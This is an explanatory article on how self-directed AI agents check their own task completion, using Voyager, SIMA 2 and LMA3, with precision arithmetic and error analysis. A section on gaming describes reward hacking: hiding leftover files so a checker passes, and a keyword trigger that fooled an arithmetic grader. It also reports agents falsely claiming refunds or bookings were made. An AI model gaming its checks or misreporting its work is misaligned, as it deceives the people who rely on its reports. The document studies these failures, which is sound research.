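# Self-verification of task completion by agents that set their own tasks

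## How an agent that sets its own tasks decides it has finished

An AI agent is a program, now usually a language model with tools, that acts over many steps in an environment such as a file system, a web browser or a game. Software called a harness runs the model in a loop, feeds back the results of its actions and decides when to stop. Most agents work on tasks set by a person or a benchmark, and benchmark tasks normally come with a test of success. A smaller class of agents invent their own tasks. Often the agent itself, or a second instance of the same model, decides when each of these tasks is finished, which is called self-verification.

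Suppose someone leaves an agent running on a laptop with a standing instruction to make itself useful. It lists the files on the disk and decides to tidy the project folder. It then works in a five-step loop.

1. Propose. The model reads the state of its environment, and usually a record of what has worked before, and names a task. A task that comes from the agent, or from another instance of the same model, is a self-set task.
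2. Attempt. The agent moves files, renames some, deletes what look like duplicates.
3. Check. Something returns a verdict of "complete" or "not complete". This check can be a test program, a proof checker, a person or a prompted model. A check that consists of a language model prompted to judge the attempt is a critic.
4. Store or learn. After a favourable verdict the agent may save the script it used in a skill library, a store of programs or instructions for later reuse. If the model is in training, the verdict becomes a reward that makes similar behaviour more likely. After an unfavourable one it tries again or gives up.
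5. Propose the next task, in the light of what the record now lists as done.

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a Minecraft agent built on this loop, with a language-model critic at the third step. Both of the following steps use the verdict, so a mistake in it affects them as well. For example, if an agent wrongly concludes that the folder is tidy, it may keep a bad tidying script and run it on the next folder.

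Benchmark designers can write tests because they know the tasks, but nobody can write a test in advance for a task that an agent has yet to set itself. Wang and colleagues give this as their reason for having a critic check the agent's work, because the alternative was to code a success checker by hand for every task the agent came up with. *SmartSnap* (2025), which deals with agents that operate graphical interfaces, describes earlier projects that used hand-written scripts to check open-ended tasks, and concludes that the scripts took too much labour to use at scale.

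The idea is older than language-model agents. Researchers call agents that generate and pursue their own goals autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "goal". *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward for such agents as coming from a goal-satisfaction function, not from the environment.

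*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) formally defines a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal and R is a function that measures progress towards it. Engineers supply both parts in ordinary multi-goal reinforcement learning, but an autotelic agent has to supply them itself. By this definition, "tidy the project folder" is only half a goal, because it includes no way to judge whether a folder with forty neatly named files at the top level is tidy.

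### Three questions that get run together

"The agent grades itself" can mean several things, depending on who chose the task, who wrote the check, and what evidence the check uses.

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from whether its criteria for success are its own. A system can easily have one without the other. A thermostat evaluates its own behaviour by comparing the room's temperature with a set temperature, but a person chose that setting. The laptop agent could be the reverse case, since it chose to tidy the folder but its owner might be the one who judges the result.

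An agent can also write the check for a task that somebody else set. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, gave 19 models the instructions for 222 benchmark tasks and had them write test programs, which had to accept every valid solution and reject invalid ones. The programs rejected between 79% and 96% of the invalid solutions, depending on the model, but accepted only 21% to 70% of the valid ones. In one customer-service task about a credit card, the agent wrote a list of permitted operations and left out a harmless lookup that the rules allowed. Its program then rejected all nine valid solutions. The agent's trial run could not expose the omission because its trial solution left out the same lookup. The program rejected that solution too, but because the agent had used up its allowance of test executions. The agent acknowledged that it had not finished testing whether correct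 solutions pass, but the program was submitted anyway. Such mistakes are hard for an agent to catch because it writes both the check and the trial solution from the same wrong idea of the task.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers from themselves, from other models in the same family and from unrelated models. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from unrelated models.

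Evidence is the easiest of the three to overlook. A critic checking the tidied folder might see the agent's closing message, a list of the files, or the result of starting the project's program to see whether it still runs. If one of the "duplicates" was a settings file that the program needs, only the last would reveal the mistake, however capable the critic. *OpenComputer* (2026) describes the same problem with judges that look at screenshots. A screenshot of a terminal shows only one scroll position, so the judge has to guess at the earlier output and the state of the files.

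Closing messages can be misleading as well as incomplete. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied customer-service agents whose actual results were recorded in a database. In nearly half of the failed attempts at airline and retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming it had made a booking change or issued a refund that was not in the database. Advani then asked five language models to identify these cases from the transcripts, using five different prompts. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The models gave markedly higher completion scores to confidently worded transcripts, whether or not the task had been completed.

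A check is strictly external if the agent did not write it and cannot influence it, and if it rests on evidence the agent did not produce. The owner comes close to this by opening the folder and starting the program, but not by reading the closing message, because the agent wrote that message, even though a person is checking it.

### What a verdict of "complete" is worth

A check can accept a task as complete when it is not, which is a false completion, or judge a task incomplete when the agent has completed it, which is a false rejection. Agents do sometimes fail to notice their own successes. In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated houses, where the agent gets only a first-person view and must end by reporting the state of the task. Two of the models each reached the required state in about 40% of episodes, but one went on to report it correctly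 in 37% of all episodes and the other in 17%. The model with the lower rate often reached the goal and then kept acting until it ran out of steps.

Anyone relying on an agent's list of finished tasks wants to know the precision of the check, meaning the share of accepted completions that are real. Let s be the real success rate of the agent's attempts, t the share of real successes that the check accepts, and f the share of failures that it accepts. Out of all attempts, a fraction s·t are successes that pass and a fraction (1 − s)·f are failures that pass, so

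precision = s·t / (s·t + (1 − s)·f)

Take t = 0.9 and f = 0.1. These are realistic values: Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, measured 0.91 and 0.09 for a language-model check in a text-based kitchen game. For 1,000 attempts the formula gives:

| Real success rate s | Real successes accepted | False completions | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
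| 0.9 | 810 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 450 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 270 | 70 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 45 | 95 | 0.32 |

The check is the same in every row, but its precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. When the agent succeeds half the time, nine in ten of the tasks it accepts are actually complete. When it succeeds one time in ten, only half are. This is because the odds that an accepted task is complete equal the odds of success before checking, s/(1 − s), multiplied by t/f, which is nine for this check. To get back to 0.90 precision at s = 0.1 with t unchanged, f would have to fall from 10% to about 1.1%.

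This matters more for self-set tasks than for a fixed benchmark because self-set tasks change. Teodorescu and colleagues describe autotelic agents as building their own curriculum, from easy goals to increasingly hard ones. An agent that keeps proposing tasks at the edge of its ability deliberately keeps its success rate, s, low, and it relies most on its check when a favourable verdict is weak evidence that it has succeeded.

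A verdict of "not complete", by contrast, is more reliable on harder tasks. With the same t and f, about 10% of rejected attempts are successes at s = 0.5, compared with about 1% at s = 0.1.

The pattern appears in data from agents working on tasks set by people. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents through command-line tasks and identified when each first had a complete solution. They rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, ran the official test on it, and compared the outcome with the results of the agent's own checks. On average, the agents' checks passed 90% of correct solutions and caught 61% of wrong ones, so f was nearly 0.4. Precision averaged 51.5%.

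Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, got its first solution right 12% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's checks were better at catching errors (70% against 58%), but their precision was 30%, compared with 67% for Opus. Both precision figures are within a point of what the formula predicts. Precision is therefore a poor way to compare two checks unless the agents using them succeed about equally often. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives the same warning about two checks in its own training experiments.

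Retrying increases false completions as well as real successes. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the agent retries until the check accepts, the chance that the accepted result is real equals the check's precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) calls this a precision ceiling. With s = 0.1 and the check above, one attempt gives a 9% chance of a real success and a 9% chance of a false completion. With up to four attempts, both rise to about 27%. A critic that also explains what went wrong can raise s on the next attempt, which makes retrying more effective than this calculation suggests.

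The formula also treats t and f as fixed, but both can change. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems mainly lower t. The judging models tend to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is more often wrong. If t drops to 0.6 at s = 0.1, precision falls from 0.50 to 0.40. As for f, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a check that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. An agent that improves may therefore raise both s and f, and it is hard to predict whether precision will rise or fall.

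### Mistakes and gaming

The errors described so far occur without the agent gaming the check. An agent games the check when it gets more favourable verdicts without actually succeeding more often. When this happens in training, it is called reward hacking.

The same flaw in a check can let an agent benefit from a mistake or game the check. Suppose a script checks the project folder by counting loose files but ignores hidden ones. If an agent overlooks a few hidden files and the script returns "complete", the agent has benefited from a mistake. It is gaming the script if it has learned to rename its leftover files so that they become hidden. This doesn't require intent, because training reinforces whatever behavior earned the reward, including the renaming.

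Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors in a check from systematic ones. Among right answers, or among wrong ones, a random error is equally likely whatever the answer contains, so a model cannot learn to cause it. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, which a model can learn to produce. They cite an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the check for simple arithmetic tasks wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model trained with this check had a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound check. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this drop, because the model never learned to exploit it.

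Gaming raises f even though the check stays the same, so a value of f measured before training can be much too low afterwards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracked this with two language-model checks on medical questions. As training went on, models kept earning credit on new criteria, and some of that credit was undeserved. Under the weaker check, the undeserved share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points as the model drifted towards the check's mistakes. Under the stronger check, it stayed between 15% and 21%, with no such drift.

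An agent that sets its own tasks can also collect favourable verdicts by drifting towards tasks on which its check is lenient. For example, "Tidy the project folder" is vague enough that a critic might pass almost any result. Whether an agent does this depends on what it gains from a favourable verdict and on whether anything outside the loop ever contradicts one.

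## Voyager: a language-model critic in Minecraft

Minecraft players collect materials, turn them into tools and use the tools to reach rarer materials. The game sets no final goal, so an agent has to find its own tasks. In 2023, Wang and colleagues built Voyager, an agent that does this using GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. They did not train the model, so everything the agent learned went into its prompts and skill library. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later game agents still use the same kind of loop.

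### One task from proposal to storage

The published prompts contain enough examples to follow a simple task, crafting a wooden pickaxe, through the whole loop.

Voyager starts with a prompt that Wang and colleagues call the automatic curriculum. The prompt gives GPT-4 an overall aim, to discover as many diverse things as possible, and lists the agent's inventory, surroundings, completed tasks and failed tasks. GPT-4 has to reason about the agent's progress and then name one task in a short format such as "Craft [quantity] [item]". The task should be new but not too hard for the agent's current skills and materials. An agent that has gathered some wood might get "Craft 1 wooden pickaxe".

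GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program for the task in response to a second prompt. This prompt includes basic commands for exploring, mining and crafting and the five programs in the skill library that best match the situation. The harness runs the new program in the game and collects two kinds of feedback. The program posts messages in the game's chat as it runs, for example that it cannot make a stick because it needs two more planks. The code interpreter returns an error if the program crashes or refers to an item that doesn't exist.

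Another instance of GPT-4 then acts as the critic. It receives the task and the agent's state after the program has run, and returns its reasoning, a verdict of true or false, and a critique. In one example from the critic's prompt, the agent has a crafting table, six spruce planks and four sticks, but no pickaxe. The verdict is false, and the critique is to craft the pickaxe from three planks and two sticks.

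The critique goes into the prompt for the next round of code generation, along with the old program, the chat messages and any error. When the critic accepts a result, the harness saves the program in the skill library and adds the task to the completed list. If the critic has not accepted a result after four rounds, the harness adds the task to the failed list and gets another from the curriculum.

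### What the critic has to go on

The critic's prompt lists the biome, the time of day, nearby blocks, health, hunger, position, equipment, inventory and the contents of known chests, plus some general advice about the task. It doesn't include the agent's own account of what it did. The critic doesn't receive chat messages either, so printing "zombie killed" in the chat doesn't affect its verdict. In this respect Voyager's critic is better placed than the models in Advani's study, which had to judge customer-service transcripts full of the agent's own claims.

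The weakness is that the evidence describes a single moment. The critic gets the final inventory but not the one the agent started with, and many tasks are about a change. Worked examples in the prompt show GPT-4 how to infer an event from the traces it leaves, and these inferences can go wrong:

| Task | Evidence in the example | Verdict | How the same evidence could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
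| Mine 3 wood logs | Four logs in the inventory | Complete | The agent already had the logs |
| Kill 1 zombie | Rotten flesh in the inventory | Complete | The flesh came from an earlier fight |
| Eat 1 item of food | Hunger bar at its maximum of 20 | Complete | The agent was not hungry to begin with |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat among the nearby blocks | Complete | The wheat was already growing there |

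A success can also leave no trace. Zombies do not always drop flesh, so an agent can kill one and get no flesh as evidence.

*Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Minecraft agent, built on Voyager's simulation environment, whose critic receives the inventory changes after each action. A critic can then distinguish newly acquired rotten flesh from what the agent already had, but it still has to infer how the agent got it.

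The prompt for writing code includes a reminder that the completeness check uses the final inventory, so GPT-4 has this information when it writes a program. Voyager has no training step that could reinforce gaming the check, but a program could still pass "Mine 3 wood logs" by taking logs out of a chest instead of mining them.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues ran each method three times, with a limit of 160 prompting iterations per run. Each iteration is one round of code generation. Voyager's runs obtained 63, 58 and 67 different items, an average of 63. AutoGPT, a program that splits a goal into subgoals, obtained 11, 22 and 25 items after the researchers adapted it to Minecraft. All three Voyager runs reached iron tools, after 21 iterations on average, and one reached diamond tools.

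The items and tool levels in the headline results are facts about the game, so these results don't depend on the critic's verdicts. If the critic had wrongly accepted every task, the agent's list of completed tasks would have been worthless, but a diamond sword would still have counted only if it was in the inventory. The headline results are therefore poor evidence of how often the critic was right.

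When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the number of items fell by 73%. They explain in an appendix that the agent then wrote a program for every task, revised it three times and moved on, whether or not an earlier version had worked. At four iterations per task, 160 iterations are enough for only 40 tasks, while an agent with a critic can leave an easy task after one. The agent also lost the critiques that would have guided its revisions. The 73% drop therefore measures the value of having some signal about when to stop and what to fix. Finding out how accurate that signal has to be would have required comparing the critic with a better or worse check, such as a program that reads the inventory.

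Results from two of the comparison agents suggest that the choice of tasks matters at least as much. Reflexion, a method in which a model reflects on its mistakes before trying again, had the same critic as Voyager but neither its curriculum nor its skill library. Its only task was to explore the world and get as many items as possible, which no inventory can show to be complete. It found five items in each run. AutoGPT had no critic and counted a subgoal as complete if the program ran without an error. Despite this very lenient check, it found almost four times as many items as Reflexion. The two agents differ in other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence, but a test on Voyager itself supports the same conclusion. When the researchers kept the critic but replaced the curriculum with randomly chosen items, Voyager found 93% fewer items.

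### Errors in the verdicts and in the tasks

Wang and colleagues tested how well the agent retrieves stored programs, on 309 samples, but they report no similar test of the critic and do not measure its false-completion rate. The only critic error they describe is a false rejection, in which the critic sometimes failed to recognise spider string in the inventory as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. The critic's prompt has a worked example for zombies and rotten flesh, but none for spiders.

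False rejection may not have been the critic's most common error. It is easy to notice because the agent keeps trying to do something it has already done. After a false completion, the agent moves on to the next task, and a researcher would have to check the game to find the error.

The curriculum also occasionally set impossible tasks that required a "copper sword" or a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in the game at the time. Accepting any attempt at such a task would be a false completion. An inventory check handles this case well because the item can never appear in the inventory, and the agent gives up after four rounds.

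### Why buildings needed a human critic

The version of GPT-4 available to Wang and colleagues accepted only text. The list of nearby blocks it was given included their names but not their positions, so a house and a heap of planks could produce the same list.

The researchers dealt with tasks the critic couldn't verify mainly by excluding them. The curriculum prompt rules out any task that can't be verified from the player's status alone, and gives placing, building, planting and trading as examples. Voyager could therefore choose freely only among tasks that its critic could judge.

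People replaced the language-model critic when Voyager built a house and a Nether portal, a frame that leads to another region of the game. They looked at the structure and told the agent what to correct. People could also replace the curriculum by breaking the job into smaller steps. Wang and colleagues show the finished structures but give no success rate.

*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) rebuilt Voyager around GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that accepts images, and replaced the human critic with one that judged screenshots taken from the character's position. For the test, Smyth and Suglia switched off the curriculum, chose five structures themselves and had the agent attempt each one ten times. They then checked the critic's verdicts by hand. The critic accepted 20 of the 50 attempts, and 18 of those were real completions, a precision of 90%. Both false completions were pyramids,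 and the critic had accepted only four pyramids. It accepted two of the 32 failed attempts, or about 6%.

This is the closest thing to a measured error rate for Voyager's critic, but it comes from a small sample, a different model and tasks that people set. The agent also had some control over the evidence. Smyth and Suglia instructed it to move to a good viewpoint after building, and to move again if something blocked the view, but it often ignored the second instruction.

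### How a wrong verdict affects the next task

Since the curriculum prompt includes the lists of completed and failed tasks, a wrong verdict also affects what the agent does next. Suppose the agent is carrying rotten flesh from an earlier fight, and the critic accepts "Kill 1 zombie" although the zombie got away. GPT-4 is instructed to propose new tasks, so once this one is on the completed list, it is less likely to suggest zombies again. It may well propose a more dangerous monster because the agent appears to have won the fight. The failed program also enters the skill library, where later programs can call it.

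A false rejection makes the agent look weaker than it is. The prompt labels the failed list "Failed tasks that are too hard", so a spider kill that the critic missed becomes a reason to avoid spiders. The agent has also spent up to three further rounds on a task it had finished. This kind of error can be corrected later, because the curriculum can retry a failed task. The agent may repeat a completed task when it needs more materials, but no step in the loop rechecks the original verdict.

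GPT-4 can detect some false completions because it reads the actual inventory when it proposes a task. If the critic wrongly accepts that the agent has obtained an iron pickaxe, the inventory won't contain one. Mistakes about killing, eating or planting are likely to last longer because the inventory doesn't contradict them.

### Retrying until the critic accepts

Voyager stops retrying at the first favourable verdict, so a failing agent gives its critic up to four chances to make a mistake. The following calculation is an illustration with an invented error rate. Suppose a task is beyond the agent's ability, so that every attempt fails, and the critic has an independent chance f = 0.1 of accepting each failed attempt. The chance that it rejects all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. The chance that it accepts one of them is therefore

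1 − (1 − f)⁴ = 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34

A critic that wrongly accepts one failed attempt in ten (f = 0.1) eventually marks as complete about a third of the tasks the agent cannot do. That share is 8% when f = 0.02 and 76% when f = 0.3.

It is a strong assumption that the critic's mistakes are independent from round to round, because a mistake usually has a cause, and the cause often persists. If old rotten flesh misleads the critic in the first round, it will still be in the inventory in the second. Wang and colleagues also ran the critic at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so the same state should produce much the same verdict each time.

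In the extreme case, the critic accepts every failure on one task in ten and no failures on the others. Four attempts then lead to false completions on 10% of tasks, the same as one attempt. In an intermediate case, the critic has a 50% chance of accepting each failure on a fifth of the tasks and accepts no failures on the rest. One attempt again leads to false completions on an average of 10% of tasks, but four attempts raise this to about 19%.

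Correlated errors of this kind therefore do less damage than independent ones when the agent retries a task, but they are harder to remove. Asking the critic a second time would expose many independent errors, but an error with a lasting cause would probably be repeated. It would also recur whenever the agent set itself a similar task.

Retrying can also increase f from one round to the next. The agent rewrites its program in response to the critique, and the new program may fix what the critic objected to without completing the task. If the critic is more likely to accept each new failure than the last, the total can exceed 34%.

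*Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) tests a similar loop in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks. A language model wrote plans and a language-model verifier judged them, until the verifier accepted a plan or 15 rounds had passed. The researchers then checked the final plans with VAL, a program that determines exactly whether a plan works. Of the 100 final plans, 55 were valid. The verifier accepted 54 of these, along with 38 of the 45 invalid plans.

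That 84% is the error rate after all the retries, so it may be much higher than the chance of accepting any single bad plan. If every plan in those 45 runs was invalid and the errors were independent, a 12% or so chance of accepting each plan would be enough to produce it. A verifier that accepted most bad plans on the first check would also produce it.

### SIMA 2 and other later game agents

Later game agents can judge what is on the screen, and some train on those judgments. Google DeepMind (2025) announced one of these, SIMA 2, in November 2025. It sees only the screen image and plays three-dimensional games with a keyboard and mouse. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that first learned from recordings of human play. After that, it can practise in unfamiliar games without further human demonstrations.

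In *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), one Gemini model follows the game and proposes tasks that the agent can probably achieve from its current position. Another Gemini model scores the video of each attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers task completion and directedness, meaning that the agent avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The agent then trains on the scored attempts.

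While writing the rubric, the team adjusted the prompt until the scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of recorded attempts in a small dataset. These preferences show which attempt was better, but not whether either succeeded, so a rubric could rank every pair correctly and still give failed attempts more than 50 points. The team reports no rate of false completions or false rejections for the scoring model.

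The team's main experiment used ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not previously been trained on. At first, the agent scored above 50 on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average was higher than that of experienced human players. The Gemini model that supplied the training scores also graded these final attempts and the human ones, so the higher scores could reflect real improvement, learning what earns a high score, or both. The team used stronger checks in other experiments, including programs that read on-screen text in ASKA and panels of five human raters for several other games, but reports no such results for the fixed set of practice tasks.

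A separate test gives better evidence. The team let Gemini propose the tasks, trained the agent on its scored attempts, and then manually instructed it through the sequence of tools and buildings needed to progress in the game. The trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Lenient scoring cannot explain this result, because the shelter exists in the game. The test does not show how many of the accepted practice attempts had actually succeeded, and it measures the agent's skill only at tasks that people chose.

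The team also trained SIMA 2 in scenes from Genie 3, a model that generates interactive worlds. The scores, again all from Gemini, rose on nearly all the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks in new scenes.

SIMA 2's verdicts influence the choice of tasks, as Voyager's do. But Voyager's curriculum tends to steer away from failed tasks, whereas SIMA 2's task setter can concentrate on skills with low scores. This is how the agent learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. If a weak skill were scored too high, the agent would practice other skills instead.

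*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the results of a related loop with an external check. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, proposed tasks in Game Boy games, attempted them and judged its own success. If it judged a task complete, it had to succeed again from a starting position altered by a few random button presses. The researchers trained a model on the attempts that passed this second round and tested it on tasks with hand-made completion checks, which compare game frames. The trained model did worse than the agent had before training.

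The second round guards against lucky successes, but the same model judged both rounds and could make the same mistake twice. False completions could explain the drop in test performance, but so could the training method or the choice of practice tasks.

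## LMA3: a kitchen-game agent that writes and scores its own goals

Colas and colleagues measured how often LMA3's checks were wrong, which the Voyager and SIMA 2 papers do not report for their agents. They built LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent) in 2023 to play a text game called CookingWorld. The agent is in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It chooses commands such as "take knife", and the game responds to each with a short description of the result. Each episode lasts 25 steps and begins from the same state. The game supplies no goals or score.

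### Three jobs for one model

ChatGPT, in the GPT-3.5 version of early 2023, does three jobs for the agent, each with its own prompt.

The first is to describe what happened. After each episode, ChatGPT reads the trajectory, the full record of commands and responses, and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. These need not include the goal the agent was pursuing. If the agent set out to roast an apple but only got as far as opening the fridge, the episode becomes a successful example of opening the fridge. Colas and colleagues call this part of the system the relabeler.

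The second job is to invent goals. For roughly the first 4,000 episodes, the agent practises only goals from earlier descriptions. After that, ChatGPT sees the previous trajectory and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached, proposes a new goal, and breaks it into two to four goals from the list. For example, it split a meal of roasted potato slices and fried diced apple into dicing and frying the apple, slicing the potato, and cooking the potato in the oven.

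ChatGPT's third job is to reread the trajectory and decide whether the agent achieved the main goal, each subgoal, and each goal the relabeler listed.

LMA3 chooses the agent's moves without ChatGPT. It keeps a dictionary with one action sequence for each goal it has been credited with achieving, and replays that sequence when the goal comes up again. For a compound goal, it plays several sequences in a row, then takes random actions. This crude method works because the kitchen is always the same, and it limited the number of paid calls to ChatGPT.

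LMA3's check uses better evidence than Voyager's critic, which received only the final state. A trajectory shows whether the agent sliced the potato or found it already sliced. The responses in the trajectory come from the game, so the agent cannot insert its own claims there.

### Why two calls are not two opinions

LMA3 checks the relabeler's list because the relabeler may describe things that never happened. The relabeler's prompt asks for the most "interesting, impressive, novel or creative" goals the player achieved, and it runs at a high temperature of 0.9. The check runs at temperature zero, and the examples in its prompt include rejected goals, such as cooking an omelette in a game that has no omelettes.

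These differences should help the check catch some invented descriptions. But the same model reads the same text both times, so it may well repeat a misunderstanding. Suppose the relabeler produces 1,000 descriptions, of which 200 are false. If the check accepts 9% of false descriptions, 18 get through. If ChatGPT accepts half of its own false descriptions, 100 get through, even though it may still accept only 9% of those written by others.

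Even different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the overlap is larger between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that n correlated ones are worth:

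n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation. Ten judges with ρ = 0.21 are worth about 3.5, which matches the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Two calls to one model with a correlation of, say, 0.8 would be worth 1.1.

In *AgentHER*, Ding (2026) tested whether a second judge improves a system that relabels failed attempts at web tasks. People found 5.9% of the accepted labels invalid with one judge, 4.4% with two calls to the same model and 2.9% with two different models. This order is expected, but the samples contained only about ten, six and four invalid labels. The single judge was also a different model from the one that Ding called twice, so the first comparison changes both the model and the number of calls. Lu and colleagues provide stronger support. Across 37 models, they found that checking helped least when a model checked its own answers and most when the checker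 came from another family.

### How often the check was wrong

Colas and colleagues had people label 100 trajectories and compared the labels with ChatGPT's verdicts. They report the results as percentages, which correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 56 real successes | 51 | 5 |
| 44 failures | 4 | 40 |

The false positive and false negative rates are both about 9%. Precision is 93% (51 of 55), but it would be lower for goals the agent rarely reaches, which probably include most of the elaborate meals ChatGPT generates.

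The sample is also small. With four errors in 44 failures, the true false-completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Colas and colleagues do not report separate rates for concrete and abstract goals, or for goals that came from the relabeler, so the 9% may not apply to the relabeler's own mistakes. The table covers only whether the agent reached the goal, but LMA3 also uses the step at which it did so to decide where a stored sequence ends.

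### Two evaluations that measure different things

Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions. Different wordings of the same goal, such as "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple", count separately. The total measures how varied the descriptions were, but not how many different things the agent could do or how many of the descriptions were true.

To test whether the agent had learned anything people would recognise as useful, the researchers wrote 69 goals, such as slicing the red apple or opening the dishwasher, and a program to check each one. LMA3 had no access to these goals or programs during training. Its final score averaged 0.98 over five runs. An agent trained directly on the 69 goals scored 1.00.

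The 0.98 success rate depends on an extra step after training. Without letting the agent explore further, the researchers searched its stored sequences for any that achieved the 69 goals, using an oracle, a hard-coded function that recognises each goal without error. The success rate was lower before this step because, as Colas and colleagues explain, the agent had often done the right thing but described it as something else. The final score is therefore good evidence that the agent's memory contained useful behaviour, but it is little help in judging whether ChatGPT had labelled that behaviour correctly, because the oracle replaced ChatGPT's labels.

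The other evaluation, which the paper calls "self-evaluated performance", covers the goals the agents found themselves. For each run, the researchers sampled 200 of the agent's own goals, 200 that no other agent had found, and 200 that only other agents had found. Nobody had written programs to check these goals, so ChatGPT decided whether each attempt succeeded.

If the check made the same proportion of errors here as in the sample of 100, it would be possible to correct the scores. With a real success rate s, the check accepts a share a = 0.91s + 0.09(1 − s) of attempts, so

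s = (a − 0.09) / 0.82

An agent that never succeeded would still score about 9%, and a score of 70% would mean a real success rate of about 74%.

This correction is unreliable for the agent's own goals, because they entered the dictionary through the same model's judgments. Suppose slicing a potato became a goal because ChatGPT wrongly credited a sequence with achieving it. When the agent replays that sequence for the evaluation, the unchanging kitchen returns the same responses, and ChatGPT, at temperature zero, will probably make the same mistake and count the goal as mastered. This is less likely for goals found only by other agents, since the agent has no stored sequence that ChatGPT has already accepted for them.

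### How a short mistake can displace a correct skill

If LMA3 reaches a goal more than once, it keeps only the shortest action sequence. This is sensible when every credited sequence works, because the shortest one wastes the fewest steps. But a sequence that stops before the goal is complete tends to be shorter than one that completes it, so a single false credit can cause LMA3 to replace a working sequence with one that fails. This risk is inferred from the rule, and Colas and colleagues do not discuss it.

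The relabeler's prompt contains this kind of mistake. In one worked example, the player takes a yellow potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the sample answer lists the cutting at step 84. A sequence ending at step 84 would leave the potato whole. The prompt for the check includes the same trajectory with the correct step. Colas and colleagues do not explain which step LMA3 uses if the two calls disagree.

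Suppose ChatGPT copies this mistake in an actual episode. The following example is invented, but it follows LMA3's rules for the goal "slice the yellow potato":

| Episode | What the agent does | Step credited | Sequence stored afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Opens the drawer, takes the knife, takes the potato, slices it | 4 | All four actions |
| 2 | The same four actions | 3 | The first three, without the slicing |
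| 3 | Replays the three stored actions, then happens to slice the potato | 4 | Still the first three |

In the second episode the agent did slice the potato, so a table of right and wrong verdicts would show no error. In the third, the agent rediscovers the correct sequence but discards it because it is one action too long. When ChatGPT later invents a meal that needs potato slices, the agent picks up the potato and moves on to the next subgoal.

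A false completion can have the same effect. LMA3 sometimes explores by cutting the last sequence in a chain short at a random point. This regularly produces trajectories in which the agent has almost reached a familiar goal, and ChatGPT only has to mistake one of them for a completed goal.

The damage is hard to undo. Once the agent has stored a false sequence with fewer actions than the goal really requires, only an even shorter false sequence can replace it, because every correct sequence is too long. Colas and colleagues describe no rule for deleting a sequence that later fails.

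The risk also grows with repetition, as it does when Voyager retries a task. If each episode involving a goal has an independent 1% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in 100 episodes is about 63%. But Voyager stops once its critic accepts a result, whereas in LMA3 a correct skill can still be replaced long after the agent has learned it.

Choosing the shortest sequence among those with a favourable verdict selects for mistakes that make a task look quicker than it is. This happens without any attempt to fool the check, since LMA3 does not train ChatGPT on the verdicts and the dictionary only compares lengths.

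*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in algorithms that search for many different solutions and keep the best one of each type. In its example, a robot walks on four legs, but a faulty sensor records it as walking on three. It is faster than any real three-legged walker, so it replaces them in the collection. The proposed remedy uses a quarter of all evaluations to retest stored solutions. This works because sensor noise changes from one trial to the next. In LMA3, retesting would help much less unless it used a different check.

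It is not known how often displacement happened in LMA3. The 69-goal test could easily miss it, because the oracle searched all the stored sequences. An agent that lost the correct sequence for "slice the yellow potato" might still have that sequence stored under "cut a potato into slices".

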